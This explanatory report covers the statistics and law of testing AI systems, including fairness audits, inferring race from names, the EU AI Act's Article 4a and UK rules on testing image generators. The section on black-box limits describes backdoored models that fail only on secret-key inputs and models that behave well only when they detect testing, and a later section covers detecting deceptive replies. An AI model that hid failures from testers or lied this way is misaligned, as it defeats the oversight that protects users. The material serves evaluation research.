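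Jones and colleagues forecast risk for many more questions than they test. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce the failure, use the ten riskiest to fit a line for how risk grows with the number of questions, and extend that line to the larger number. When they used 900 questions to forecast the failure probability of the riskiest question among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is useful for deciding where to test further, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a legal limit. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as those in real use.

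### Comparing two groups

Tests for discrimination usually ask whether the system treats two groups differently, so the tester needs enough people from each. Suppose a lender's system approves 50% of one group and 45% of another. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. The number of people needed in each group is about

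n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual decisions vary. With approval rates of 0.50 and 0.45, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group.

The size of the gap between the two groups' rates matters most, because the formula for sample size divides by its square. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% takes about 385 people per group, while detecting one between 50% and 49% takes about 39,000.

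If one group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample needs about 78,000 records to include 1,560 of its members. If the tester compares the small group with everybody else in the sample, about 790 members are enough, because the tester then knows the larger group's approval rate almost exactly. That still takes roughly 40,000 records, which is a lot for a small employer. The records must also show which group each person belongs to, and they often don't.

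Comparing error rates takes even more data. In *KAISEN*, a study of audits for medical risk models, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note that the share of sick patients a model catches depends only on the patients who are sick. If a tenth of patients have the disease, finding 1,560 sick people in a group that makes up 2% of patients takes about 780,000 records.

Published audits often fall far short of this. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits can be reproduced, compares the share of hospital readmissions a model catches by race. One group had 43 readmissions from 38 patients, and the other had 31 from 24 patients. If the model catches about half the readmissions in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 23 percentage points, and somewhat wider because some patients were readmitted more than once. The test would have 80% power only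 if the true gap were about 33 points or more.

The study's audits gave 60 pass-or-fail verdicts on whether a gap exceeded 0.05. In 17 of them, the margin of error included 0.05, so the data could not show whether the gap exceeded it. Changing only the numerical settings used to run the model flipped 6 of these 17 verdicts and none of the other 43. If an auditor published only "pass" or "fail", readers would not be able to tell which verdicts were uncertain.

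With a very small group, even the most extreme result is not statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) gives a method for calculating how small is too small. In a simplified version, a system that rejects half of all applicants would reject all four members of a four-person group about 6% of the time by chance, which is above the usual 5% threshold. It would reject all five members of a five-person group about 3% of the time. If the system rejects 80% of applicants, as a hiring tool easily might, the group needs at least 14 members before the probability of rejecting them all by chance falls below 5%.

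New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Final rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (NYC DCWP, 2023) let an independent auditor exclude a category that makes up less than 2% of the audit data when calculating impact ratios. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. According to the National Law Review, the published summary must still give the auditor's reason for the exclusion, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate.

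A minimum number of people would be a better cutoff for small groups than a percentage. In an audit of a million applicants, a 1.9% group has 19,000 members, enough to detect a gap of under two percentage points, but the auditor is allowed to exclude it. In an audit of 500 applicants, a 10% group has only 50 members, but the auditor must report its impact ratio, which is mostly noise.

Roy and colleagues list three explanations for an audit that finds no disparity: none exists, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in all three cases. Regulators could identify the third case by requiring auditors to report the smallest gap their test could have detected.

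### Srivastava's limits on black-box testing

So far we have assumed that the test cases are a fair sample of real use. If they aren't, a failure can be rare in the test and common afterwards. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much a tester can then miss if they see only the system's inputs and outputs. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, but whose customer drives it in snow on almost every trip.

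If each random test case has probability e of containing the trigger (the condition that causes the failure), the chance that m independent cases all miss it is (1 − e)^m. With 1,000 cases and a trigger in 1 of every 10,000, that chance is 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. At that rate, the tester needs about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. For a trigger in 1 of every 1,000 cases, Srivastava gives the number as 2,996.

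This is the arithmetic of the rule of three again. The difference is that the trigger's frequency in real use, d, can be far higher than e, and nothing in the test reveals it. Srivastava imagines two systems, one safe and one that fails on triggers, which behave identically on everything else. Whenever the test misses the trigger, the two produce the same results, so the tester must give both the same risk estimate, although their true risks are far apart. For at least one of the two systems, the average error of any estimate is therefore at least

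(d × L / 4) × (1 − e)^m

where L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. If half of real inputs contain the trigger and it always causes the worst outcome, then 1,000 test cases with e = 1/10,000 leave an average error of at least 11 percentage points. No cleverer statistical method can reduce it, because the information isn't in the data.

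The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the tester draws cases at random from the test distribution and has no data from real use, and that the unsafe system gives no hint of its problem on any input without the trigger. The bounds describe the worst system that someone could construct, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models behave like this.

The most important way around this limit is to choose test cases deliberately instead of sampling at random. A tester who suspects that snow is a problem can film in snow. Srivastava has a second theorem for testers who choose each case in light of earlier results, but the minimum error it guarantees is much smaller. It concerns triggers scattered at random over all possible inputs, which are as rare in real use as in the test. With the same numbers as before, and L again at its maximum, the minimum error is about 0.002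 percentage points instead of 11.

Srivastava uses cryptography to argue that a careful tester could miss a trigger that is common in real use. Someone builds a system that fails only on inputs made with a secret key, and a tester without the key can't find such an input in any practical amount of time. A saboteur could therefore defeat black-box testing, provided that some standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography hold. The argument has little bearing on accidental gaps in testing, such as never trying a car in snow.

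A model that can recognise when it is being tested is a more realistic worry. If it misbehaves only when it judges that it is in real use, e is close to zero and d may be close to one. A million more test cases of the same kind would not help, though access to the model's internals might. Srivastava also calculates a sufficient number of cases for this situation, but the calculation needs samples from real use. The number is also probably too low for rare triggers, because the proof uses the size of the whole test set when estimating the average harm on triggered cases, and only the few triggered cases provide information about that harm.

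### Trading data for access and computing power

An auditor who is short of data might ask for more access to a model's internals or more computing power instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far these three resources can replace each other. They simulated three audits. In each, they trained a small neural network to do the auditor's job, varied its data, access and computing power, and compared its answers with the known truth. They measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the auditor's network. Access ranged from the model's final answer alone, to the probabilities behind it, to the hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation).

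The task in the first audit was to estimate how far a system's average predictions differ between two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with gaps of different sizes, and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries to each. With a reasonably large network, increasing the queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where 0.01 is one percentage point. Using a larger network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the system's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can calculate it without the internals.

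A real auditor would have a harder time. Half of the queries in every sample came from each group, so the simulation leaves out the problem of finding members of a 2% minority. The auditor's network was also trained on 1,155 other classifiers whose gaps were known. That is partly why 100 queries could be useful, even though the standard formula requires 1,560 people per group to detect a five-point gap.

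In the second audit, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the system's response to a different input. The researchers chose substitutes that reversed the answer but looked just as confident. They scored the auditor by AUROC, which deepfake researchers call AUC.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A detector gives each answer a score and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the tester. Lowering the threshold catches more of the manipulated answers but also flags more honest ones. The curve plots the share of manipulated answers caught against the share of honest answers wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. As with the deepfake detectors, the area under the curve is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, which here means scoring a manipulated answer higher than an honest one. If two manipulated answers score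 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the manipulated answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

An auditor who saw only the system's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the auditor's network. On average, seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per system, mostly when the auditor could also see the internals. More data could not replace this access, because an auditor who sees only the answers can't tell a plausible false one from a true one.

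### Lie detectors and new kinds of lies

The third audit used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset in which each model judges whether simple statements are true, sometimes after being told to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The detector was given the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

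The table shows the average AUROC across the four models with the largest detector. Each row includes the information in the rows above it.

| What the detector sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With access to one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. Access to more layers added little. For the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, however, 3,000 transcripts made up for the missing layer. A rule on access that works for one model may therefore require too much or too little access to another.

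A lie detector may not be good enough for use even with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.99. At a typical threshold, it could catch 95% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then among 100,000 replies it would catch 95 lies and flag about 5,000 honest replies, so roughly 98% of its alarms would be false.

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same detectors on three other kinds of lies from the dataset. In the first, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model picks a wrong option on such a question. In the third, the model describes its character as the opposite of what it usually says. Average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with all the data and full access. On the wrong-option lies, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

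More data of the familiar kind made the detectors with access to hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies. As the number of transcripts rose from 100 to 3,000, their AUROC fell by an average of 0.015 to 0.028 on new kinds of lies, while it kept rising on the familiar kind. More data hurt in seven of the 11 combinations of model and new test set and helped in the other four. The largest drop was 0.157, for Mistral's wrong choices.

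Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. This is plausible because, on Llama, the detector generalised best to lies about the model's own character, where the model may also have been told to lie.

The 3,000 transcripts also covered only about 300 different statements, so beyond a certain point the detector was getting repeats. An auditor would most want to know how well the detector would have performed with 3,000 transcripts spread over many kinds of lies, which the study doesn't show.

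The researchers could measure all this only because they already knew the answers. They had built the classifiers in the first two audits themselves, and in the third they used a dataset whose makers had first checked what each model would say under neutral conditions. Goyal and colleagues state that their method is for researchers in a controlled setting, not for auditors in the field. Outside such a dataset, often nobody knows what the model "believed", so nobody can be certain which replies are lies.

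### When more cases help

Adding cases reduces random error slowly, since halving the margin of error takes four times as many. It does not reduce errors that all the cases share. A million more recordings of speakers with a Nebraska accent would not show how well a device understands speakers with other accents, and a million more replies would not help if the judge grading them can't recognise the harm.

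More cases help when the relevant ones are present but rare, but collecting those cases on purpose usually takes much less work. Suppose a tester wants to show that a car fails in snow less than once in 1,000 trips. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 trips in snow without a failure. If snow appears in 1 of every 10,000 trips in the general test data, the tester would have to collect about 30 million trips to get that many in snow.

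The tester should then report the result for snow separately instead of averaging it with the others. The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to any customer whose snowy trips resemble those in the test, and each customer can combine it with how often they drive in snow. A single average for all conditions would apply only to customers who drive in the same mix of weather as the test.

Testers can look for cases of a condition that causes failures, such as snow, only if someone thinks of that condition. Otherwise, their best chance of finding the failures is a large random sample of real use, which a new system doesn't have yet.

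## Testing for discrimination without data on group membership

If a lender never recorded applicants' race, a tester cannot calculate and compare its approval rates for Black and white applicants, even with millions of loan decisions on file.

### Why the information is missing

Some laws deliberately keep group membership out of the records. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally bars them from asking about race except on mortgage applications. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) says the original aim was to stop malicious lenders from discriminating deliberately. Withholding race may stop a prejudiced loan officer who never meets the applicant, but it does little about a statistical model, which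 can treat two groups differently because of where they live even if nobody has entered anyone's race.

European privacy law has much the same effect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists these categories, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so a European employer can check for gaps between men and women more easily than between ethnic groups. France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics at all.

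People also decline to answer, especially when they distrust the institution that asks. This matters most when their reasons are related to the decision. Suppose a bank approves 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants, then asks everyone for their ethnicity. Majority applicants answer at the same rate whether they were approved or rejected. Among minority applicants, 80% of those approved answer, but only 40% of those rejected do. Out of 1,000 minority applicants, the bank therefore gets answers from 320 it approved and 240 it rejected. The approval rate among minority applicants who answered is 57%, so the bank measures a gap of 3 points when the real gap is 20.

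### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, gives companies a limited exception to the European restriction. The AI Act previously let only the developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to look for bias. Article 4a extends that permission to organisations that deploy those systems and to the developers and deployers of any other AI system or model.

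The use must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias. Under the text that the European Union adopted, a company must also meet six conditions:

- It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality see the data.
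- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The condition about other data is the most demanding, because the company has to rule out substitutes before it uses real data on group membership. Synthetic applicants can show whether a hiring system reacts to a foreign-sounding name, but not how the company's actual applicants have fared. The article does not mention inferred data, such as an ethnicity guessed from a surname, so it is unclear whether a company must try that too.

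The deletion duty protects people, but it makes tests hard to repeat. A company that retrains its model a year later would have to ask everybody again, and an inspector who doubted the first result could not rerun the test. The ban on access by other parties could also keep out independent auditors. The permission in Article 4a applies only to developers and deployers, and the article does not specify whether an auditor under contract counts as another party.

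For high-risk systems, the permission supports a duty to check for bias, and that duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest. For everything else, the article states that it creates no such duty. A company that suspects the result would be embarrassing can therefore choose not to collect the data.

### The arguments over widening the exception

Supporters argue in a recital to the amending regulation that detecting bias protects people from discrimination. They add that bias can also arise in systems that are not high-risk and through parties other than developers. The recital gives the example of scoring tools for public permits and licences, which could keep some groups from getting a public service. It also says the permission came so long before the duties because developers of high-risk systems need time to find and fix bias before the rules apply to them.

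The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion in January 2026. They supported the wider permission in principle but recommended keeping the test of strict necessity. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to allow the practice only where the likely harm from bias was "sufficiently serious" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

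Legislators kept the strict necessity requirement but did not adopt the wording about seriousness. Instead, they required that the possible bias be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. That rules out trivial uses, but a company could probably argue that almost any unequal treatment harms a fundamental right.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, opposed the extension altogether. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that the extension goes against the principles of data minimisation, necessity and proportionality, that using sensitive data is only one of many ways to counter discrimination, and that the Act already addressed bias in high-risk systems.

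ECNL is right that a developer can act against discrimination without knowing anyone's ethnicity, for example by removing a suspicious input or giving rejected applicants a real appeal. But the developer would not learn from either step how large the gap between groups was or whether it had closed. The objection about proportionality is stronger, because a database of customers' religion or health is dangerous if it leaks, and many AI systems are too minor to justify creating one. How often a company needs such a database depends on how well the substitutes for it work, and most of the evidence on that comes from the United States.

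### Lending without records of race

Under European law, a company should exhaust the substitutes for real data on group membership before using that data. US law keeps race out of most lenders' records, so testers there usually start with substitutes. Mortgages are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report applicants' race. For other credit, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes the general bar on collection as still in place, and points out the irony that fairness rules often restrict the data needed to test for fairness. A lender may still ask applicants for their race in a self-test, a study designed to check its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as long as it makes certain disclosures and answering is voluntary.

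In 2013 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory pricing of car loans. The Bureau, which brought similar cases against other car lenders until 2016, had inferred the borrowers' race. Critics questioned whether guesses about race could support penalties of that size, and Republican staff of a congressional committee called the method "junk science".

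Federal enforcement has become less likely since an April 2025 executive order directed agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended disparities. Inferring race has meanwhile spread to insurance, where Colorado's draft testing rules and a New York circular contemplate it when insurers have no direct data on race.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

The Bureau's method has the name Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, usually from census tables, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

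P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / S

P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. S is the sum of the same product over every race, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and someone with that name lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. The probability that this person is Black is 0.5 × 0.03 / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01), or 75%. A newer version of the method adds first names in the same way.

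The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. The method also needs public tables of race by surname and by area, which France does not have. Researchers there have used parents' country of birth instead.

A tester can then give each person the most likely label, or keep the probabilities and count the person in our example as three quarters Black and one quarter white. Xin and colleagues review earlier work which found that estimates based on labels change a good deal with the cut-off for assigning them. Dong and Wang recommend keeping the probabilities, which tends to bring results closer to those from self-reported data.

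### How wrong labels change a gap

The simplest case has two groups of equal size, A and B. A lender approves 60% of A and 40% of B, a true gap of 20 points. A proxy labels 80% of each group correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions.

The people with label A are then 80% A and 20% B, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. For label B it is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44%. The true gap of 20 points appears as 12. In general,

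apparent gap = true gap × (a + b − 1)

where a is the share of people labelled A who really are A, and b is the same share for B. Here a + b − 1 is 0.6. A tester who knew both shares could divide 12 by 0.6 and recover the 20. A larger sample would only measure the wrong number, 12, more precisely.

Unequal group sizes make this worse. If B is a tenth of the population and the proxy still labels 80% of each group correctly, only 31% of the people labeled B belong to B, because A is so much larger. The 20-point gap then appears as less than 6 points, and a lender could pass a test based on that figure without having changed anything.

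So far the errors have been harmless in one respect: they only shrink the gap. If they are related to the outcome, they can do almost anything. Go back to equal groups and 80% correct labels, and let x be the approval rate among mislabelled members of B and y the rate among mislabelled members of A. Then, in percentage points,

apparent gap = 20 + 40 × (x − y)

The apparent gap depends on which people the proxy mislabels, even when its accuracy stays at 80%. If the lender approves 40% of mislabelled members of B (x = 0.4) and 60% of mislabelled members of A (y = 0.6), they are typical of their groups and the apparent gap is again 12 points. But a proxy based on address tends to mislabel members of B who live in mostly A neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are richer, these people may be approved more often than the rest of B, while members of A who live in poorer, mostly B neighbourhoods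 may be approved less often than the rest of A. With x = 0.6 and y = 0.4, the apparent gap is 28 points. It rises to 60 if the lender approves every mislabelled member of B and no mislabelled member of A. In the opposite case it is −20, and the lender appears to favour the group it disadvantages.

### Inferred race and car insurance in North Carolina

North Carolina's public voter file contains names, addresses and self-reported race, so researchers can compare race inferred from names and addresses with people's own answers. Xin and colleagues assigned each of about 1.85 million voters in 100 ZIP codes the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They calculated racial gaps in premiums twice, once with self-reported race and once with inferred race.

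About 81% of the inferred labels were correct overall, but the method identified only about 65% of Black voters and labelled 32% of them as white. The 73.9% accuracy that the paper gives for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who were Black.

The table shows how much more each group pays per month than white voters. For the middle column, Xin and colleagues gave every voter the average premium of their self-reported group, then sorted voters by inferred race. This isolates the effect of mixing people from different groups, showing what the gaps would be if errors in inferring race were unrelated to price.

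| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

Mixing alone would have hidden about a third of the gap for Black voters, but with the actual premiums, the inferred labels overstated that gap by 29%. They understated the gap for Asian and Hispanic voters. After adjusting for age, sex and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black voters was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

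Xin and colleagues trace the overstatement to geography. The method makes more errors in ZIP codes where one race predominates, and some of the remaining error is correlated with unusually high or low premiums.

The design probably exaggerates this distortion. Premiums in the dataset vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, and the proxy for race also uses ZIP code, so ZIP code helps determine both the price and the racial label. A lender that decides mainly on individual credit records might see a smaller distortion. But the problem occurs in other data too. Studies of mortgages, where the true race is on file, have found that proxies overstate racial gaps in some analyses and understate them in others.

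Xin and colleagues conclude that a test with inferred race can serve as a diagnostic tool but not as a definitive measure of discrimination. That seems sufficient for a regulator deciding whom to investigate. It is a bigger problem for a company that has to prove its system is fair, because using inferred race could make a large gap look small.

### Inferring gender

Guessing gender also raises the question of what the true label would be. Dong and Wang present an argument with three case studies and no new measurements. They conclude that guessing people's gender is always illegitimate to some degree, because it overrides people's own account of who they are, but that a result based on the guesses can still be valid.

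Much discrimination depends on how others perceive someone. A recruiter who sees only a CV, for example, reacts to the name on it. If an applicant called Alex is a woman but the recruiter takes her for a man, her self-reported gender is the wrong label for testing whether that recruiter discriminates. A better label is the gender that recruiters infer from the name, which a tester could find out by surveying recruiters.

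The three case studies differ in how far this argument carries:

- **AI-generated images.** Nobody in the picture has a gender identity to get wrong, so perceived gender is all there is to measure.
- **Films.** Software that classifies faces frame by frame ignores voices, clothes and dialogue, which audiences use. Dong and Wang think it would arguably be more valid to identify the actors and look up their biographies.
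- **Personal names.** A name's associations depend on language. "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish, but the same spelling can stand for a character common in Chinese women's names.

The method cannot measure discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people in any of these cases, because it labels them by conventions they do not fit. Dong and Wang would therefore allow it only for aggregate results, never for decisions about individuals, and only where testers have no other reasonable way to get the same benefit. They also warn against rejecting inference outright. Companies and politicians who wanted to weaken the Bureau's powers attacked its race estimates as statistically invalid, and dismissing all such estimates as worthless would leave much discrimination undetected.

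Sometimes a tester can check for discrimination without inferring which groups real people belong to. In a well-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed the names on CVs and sent them to real employers. A tester can do the same with a hiring program, and needs no inference because the tester chose the name on each CV. This shows whether names affect the program's output, but not whether the program disadvantages real women for some other reason, such as gaps in their employment history.

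### Bounds from two separate datasets

A tester can calculate every gap between groups that is consistent with the available data, instead of guessing each person's group. Suppose a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census shows how ethnicity varies by occupation. Nobody has a table with all three variables, but these two tables limit what such a table could contain.

Suppose a bank approves 90 of 100 applicants in one occupation, and census data suggest that 20 of them belong to a minority. If all ten rejected applicants come from the minority, its approval rate is 50% and the majority's is 100%. If all ten come from the majority, the minority's rate is 100% and the majority's is 87.5%. The minority's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 50 percentage points below the majority's to 12.5 points above it.

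Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, tested this approach on simulated data. They generated 1,000 artificial populations, each with its own decision system, and paired each with 25 versions of the two incomplete datasets. That gave 25,000 cases in which they knew the true gap. For each, they calculated the gap in up to 10,000 complete tables consistent with the data and recorded the smallest and largest values.

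The range contained the true gap every time, but its average width was 57 percentage points. A regulator would learn very little from a range of −20 to +37 points. Ramineni and colleagues put more weight on the average of the possible gaps, which was almost exactly right across all the cases taken together. But an auditor has only one case, and in a single case the average was typically off by about 15 points, which is larger than many illegal gaps.

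Bounds can still settle a question when the whole range they allow falls on one side of a legal limit. US employment guidance treats a success rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. In a standard dataset on American incomes, every ratio of women's to men's success rates that the data allowed was below 80%, so the tester could be sure of a problem without any record linking a person's sex to the decision.

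The experiments used only three variables, each with two values, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Real bank data would need coarser categories or a more efficient method. Extra variables in both datasets could narrow the range, though the study does not measure by how much.

Ramineni and colleagues also tried to get a single estimate by making assumptions about the relationships missing from the data. With data on criminal defendants, two such assumptions gave almost exactly the true ratio between racial groups. With the income data, one of them gave a ratio between the sexes that was off by 0.16, which is enough to move a system across the 80% threshold. The researchers could tell which assumptions worked only because they had the complete data.

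### Audits with some of the labels

Many organisations have group data for only some people. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) examined how this affects an audit's advice. The audit compared five training methods, four of them meant to reduce bias, and recommended one. Tomar ran it on US census survey data for four prediction tasks, with different samples and random settings, while hiding between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels from the training methods.

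When Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, the recommendation changed 53.8% of the time. Hiding labels changed it less often, in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons, so that figure alone doesn't show that missing labels ruin an audit.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a rerun also drew a different sample of people, whereas hiding labels did not. The recommendation did change more often as labels became scarcer, in 20% of cases when the methods had 80% of the labels and in 43% when they had 10%. With no labels it changed in 60% of cases, partly because two of the bias-reduction methods then did exactly the same as ordinary training, and an alphabetical rule chose between the identical models. Counting those models as one lowered the figure to 44%.

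None of this shows that an auditor can measure a gap without group labels. Tomar withheld the labels only from the training methods and used the full set in evaluation to measure the true gaps. In practice, an organisation that lacks labels for training usually lacks them for evaluation too.

Another of Tomar's results shows why group labels matter for evaluation. One method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, narrowed the gap between combined race and sex groups by 8.7 points but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-off group. The system became more equal largely by getting worse for everyone. An auditor without group labels would have seen the loss of accuracy, but not whether any group had gained from it.

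Tomar recommends that audits report how many people's labels are missing, whether labels are missing more often for some groups, and how much the result changes in an ordinary rerun. The rerun needs no extra demographic data, and a regulator could reasonably require it.

### Can anyone validate a proxy without the real data?

A high accuracy rate is not enough to validate a proxy. With 80% of labels correct, the apparent gap in the earlier example ranged from −20 to 60 points, depending on which people were mislabelled. To tell which case applies, a tester needs true labels and outcomes for the same people, and this information was missing in the first place.

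A tester can partly check a proxy for group membership by comparing the number of people it puts in each group with census totals, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the totals right. The tester can also rely on a validation done with mortgage data or voter files, but must then assume that the proxy's errors relate to the outcome in the same way in car loans or hiring.

Statistical corrections need assumptions too. One correction that Xin and colleagues describe assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded traits. If a hiring model reads applicants' names, that assumption may well be false, and no one can tell from the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou proved in 2022 that proxy data alone generally give only a range for the size of a gap between groups.

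Perceived gender is a partial exception. A tester who wants to know how recruiters respond to a name can get true labels by asking recruiters which gender they associate with it, without asking applicants about their identity. This does not work for a lender who wants to know how its Black customers fare, because the lender needs the customers' actual race, not the race people infer from their names.

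For that lender, the best check is to ask a random sample of customers which group they belong to. The sample can be fairly small, but once the lender has it, the proxy adds little. If 1,000 people, half from each group, reported their true group, their answers alone would measure a gap like the one in the example to within about 6 points either way. Adding inferred labels of 80% accuracy for all remaining customers would narrow that margin to about 5 points at best. If customers' willingness to answer depends on how the lender treated them, the sample will be misleading too.

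A US lender outside the mortgage market could run such a survey as a self-test, with voluntary answers. A European lender can run one under Article 4a if it first shows that other data would be inadequate. But it cannot know how badly a proxy performs on its own customers until it has surveyed some of them, so it will probably have to rely on published cases of proxies failing elsewhere, such as the one in North Carolina.

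## Test data that cannot be held, shared or published

Privacy law keeps many testers from recording people's ethnicity or health. Other test data exist, or would be easy to make, but cannot be held, shared or published for different reasons. Making them may be a crime, a government may keep them secret, a company may owe its users confidentiality, or the data may stop working as a test once they are public.

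### Tests that would produce illegal images

The direct way to test whether an image generator can produce child sexual abuse material is to ask it for some. In the UK this could make the tester a criminal, because it is illegal to create or possess such images even if software generated them and they show no real child. The tester ends up with an illegal image only when the model's safeguards fail, which is the result that matters most.

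The UK Government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that companies are legally blocked from testing whether their models can generate child sexual abuse material, or face significant legal risk if they do. They therefore cannot tell when a safeguard fails or whether a repair has worked. Most have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A developer could, for example, count how often its filter blocks a request before the model generates an image. That would test the filter, but not what the model would produce if a request got past it.

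Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this problem. It lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. The defence can cover investigating whether someone has built or adapted a system to make prohibited material, and testing whether a system can be used to make it, including ordinary commercial models that nobody designed for abuse.

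The government first planned a defence that covered only child abuse material. In a letter, *Crime and Policing Bill*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explains that the government then widened the plan to cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. The offences listed in the final Act include possessing a "paedophile manual", so testers of chatbots as well as image generators could use the defence.

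Authorised testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). Ministers could also authorise their departmental officials. AISI expects the government to choose only "a small number of organisations". Academics and commercial auditors would have no right to test unless they were authorised.

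The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, charge fees to recover costs, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. AISI and the Home Office are to design the safeguards with outside experts, so that illegal images don't leak and researchers who have to look at them get support.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but a developer that relied on the Act alone would still risk prosecution. The minister must first make the regulations, Parliament must approve them, and the minister must then authorise the particular tester. That authorisation does not need a parliamentary vote.

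The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a system built or adapted to generate child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, possessing such a system in order to examine it could be a crime. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new law, describes the testing defence as a way for relevant organisations to hold such a system and find out what it can do. The offence has separate exceptions for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom, including people who assist Ofcom.

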